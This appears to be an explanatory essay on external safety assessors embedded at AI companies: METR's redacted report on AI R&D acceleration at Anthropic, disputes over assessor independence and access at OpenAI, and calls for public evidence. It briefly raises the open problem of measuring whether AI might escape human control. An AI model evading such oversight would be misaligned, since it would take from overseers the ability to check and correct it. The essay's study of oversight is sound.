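For its first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, METR had staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, as Nolan reported.

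METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These estimates, made by people who had seen internal data, give some support to Coxon's claim that AI could nearly do his job, but they don't address his worry about unchecked code.

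METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted it.

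Readers of the November report therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of its best evidence, much as they would have to trust a former employee bound by a strict contract. Unlike that employee, METR can say where the gaps are.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions to try to see more of the report. White (2026) replied for the company a week later, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. House of Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have little practical means of enforcing this against an American company.

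### Who chooses the assessors

Critics object that the companies choose their own assessors and can end the arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic announced its terms a month after Gyges wrote, but they don't remove the objection. An assessor's agreement with an insider is also weaker corroboration if they share a social circle.

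METR's record suggests it is willing to embarrass Anthropic anyway. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, though it agreed with the claim because of other evidence. It also found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

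OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism because Sam Altman had promised more. In September he endorsed employee-like access for independent evaluators, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse its requests for further access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more employees.

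Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that meaningful testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted narrower access and called the arrangement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That may be a sensible compromise, since refusing would have left it with even less access.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

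OpenAI also influenced the questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that thieves could use, but less so for a finding that managers had skipped a test.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control. An AI assessor often has to use personal judgement, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

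Assessors can't replace insiders under the present terms. Transluce is examining alignment tests at OpenAI, so it would have no particular reason to notice if managers cancelled a round of biological weapons tests. An employee who noticed but was not on Apollo's approved list could not discuss it with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI finding out. She would do better to go to a regulator or a lawyer.

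Assessors can make an insider's account much easier to check. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. A legislature investigating a claim about OpenAI's alignment tests would then know what to subpoena and who had a copy.
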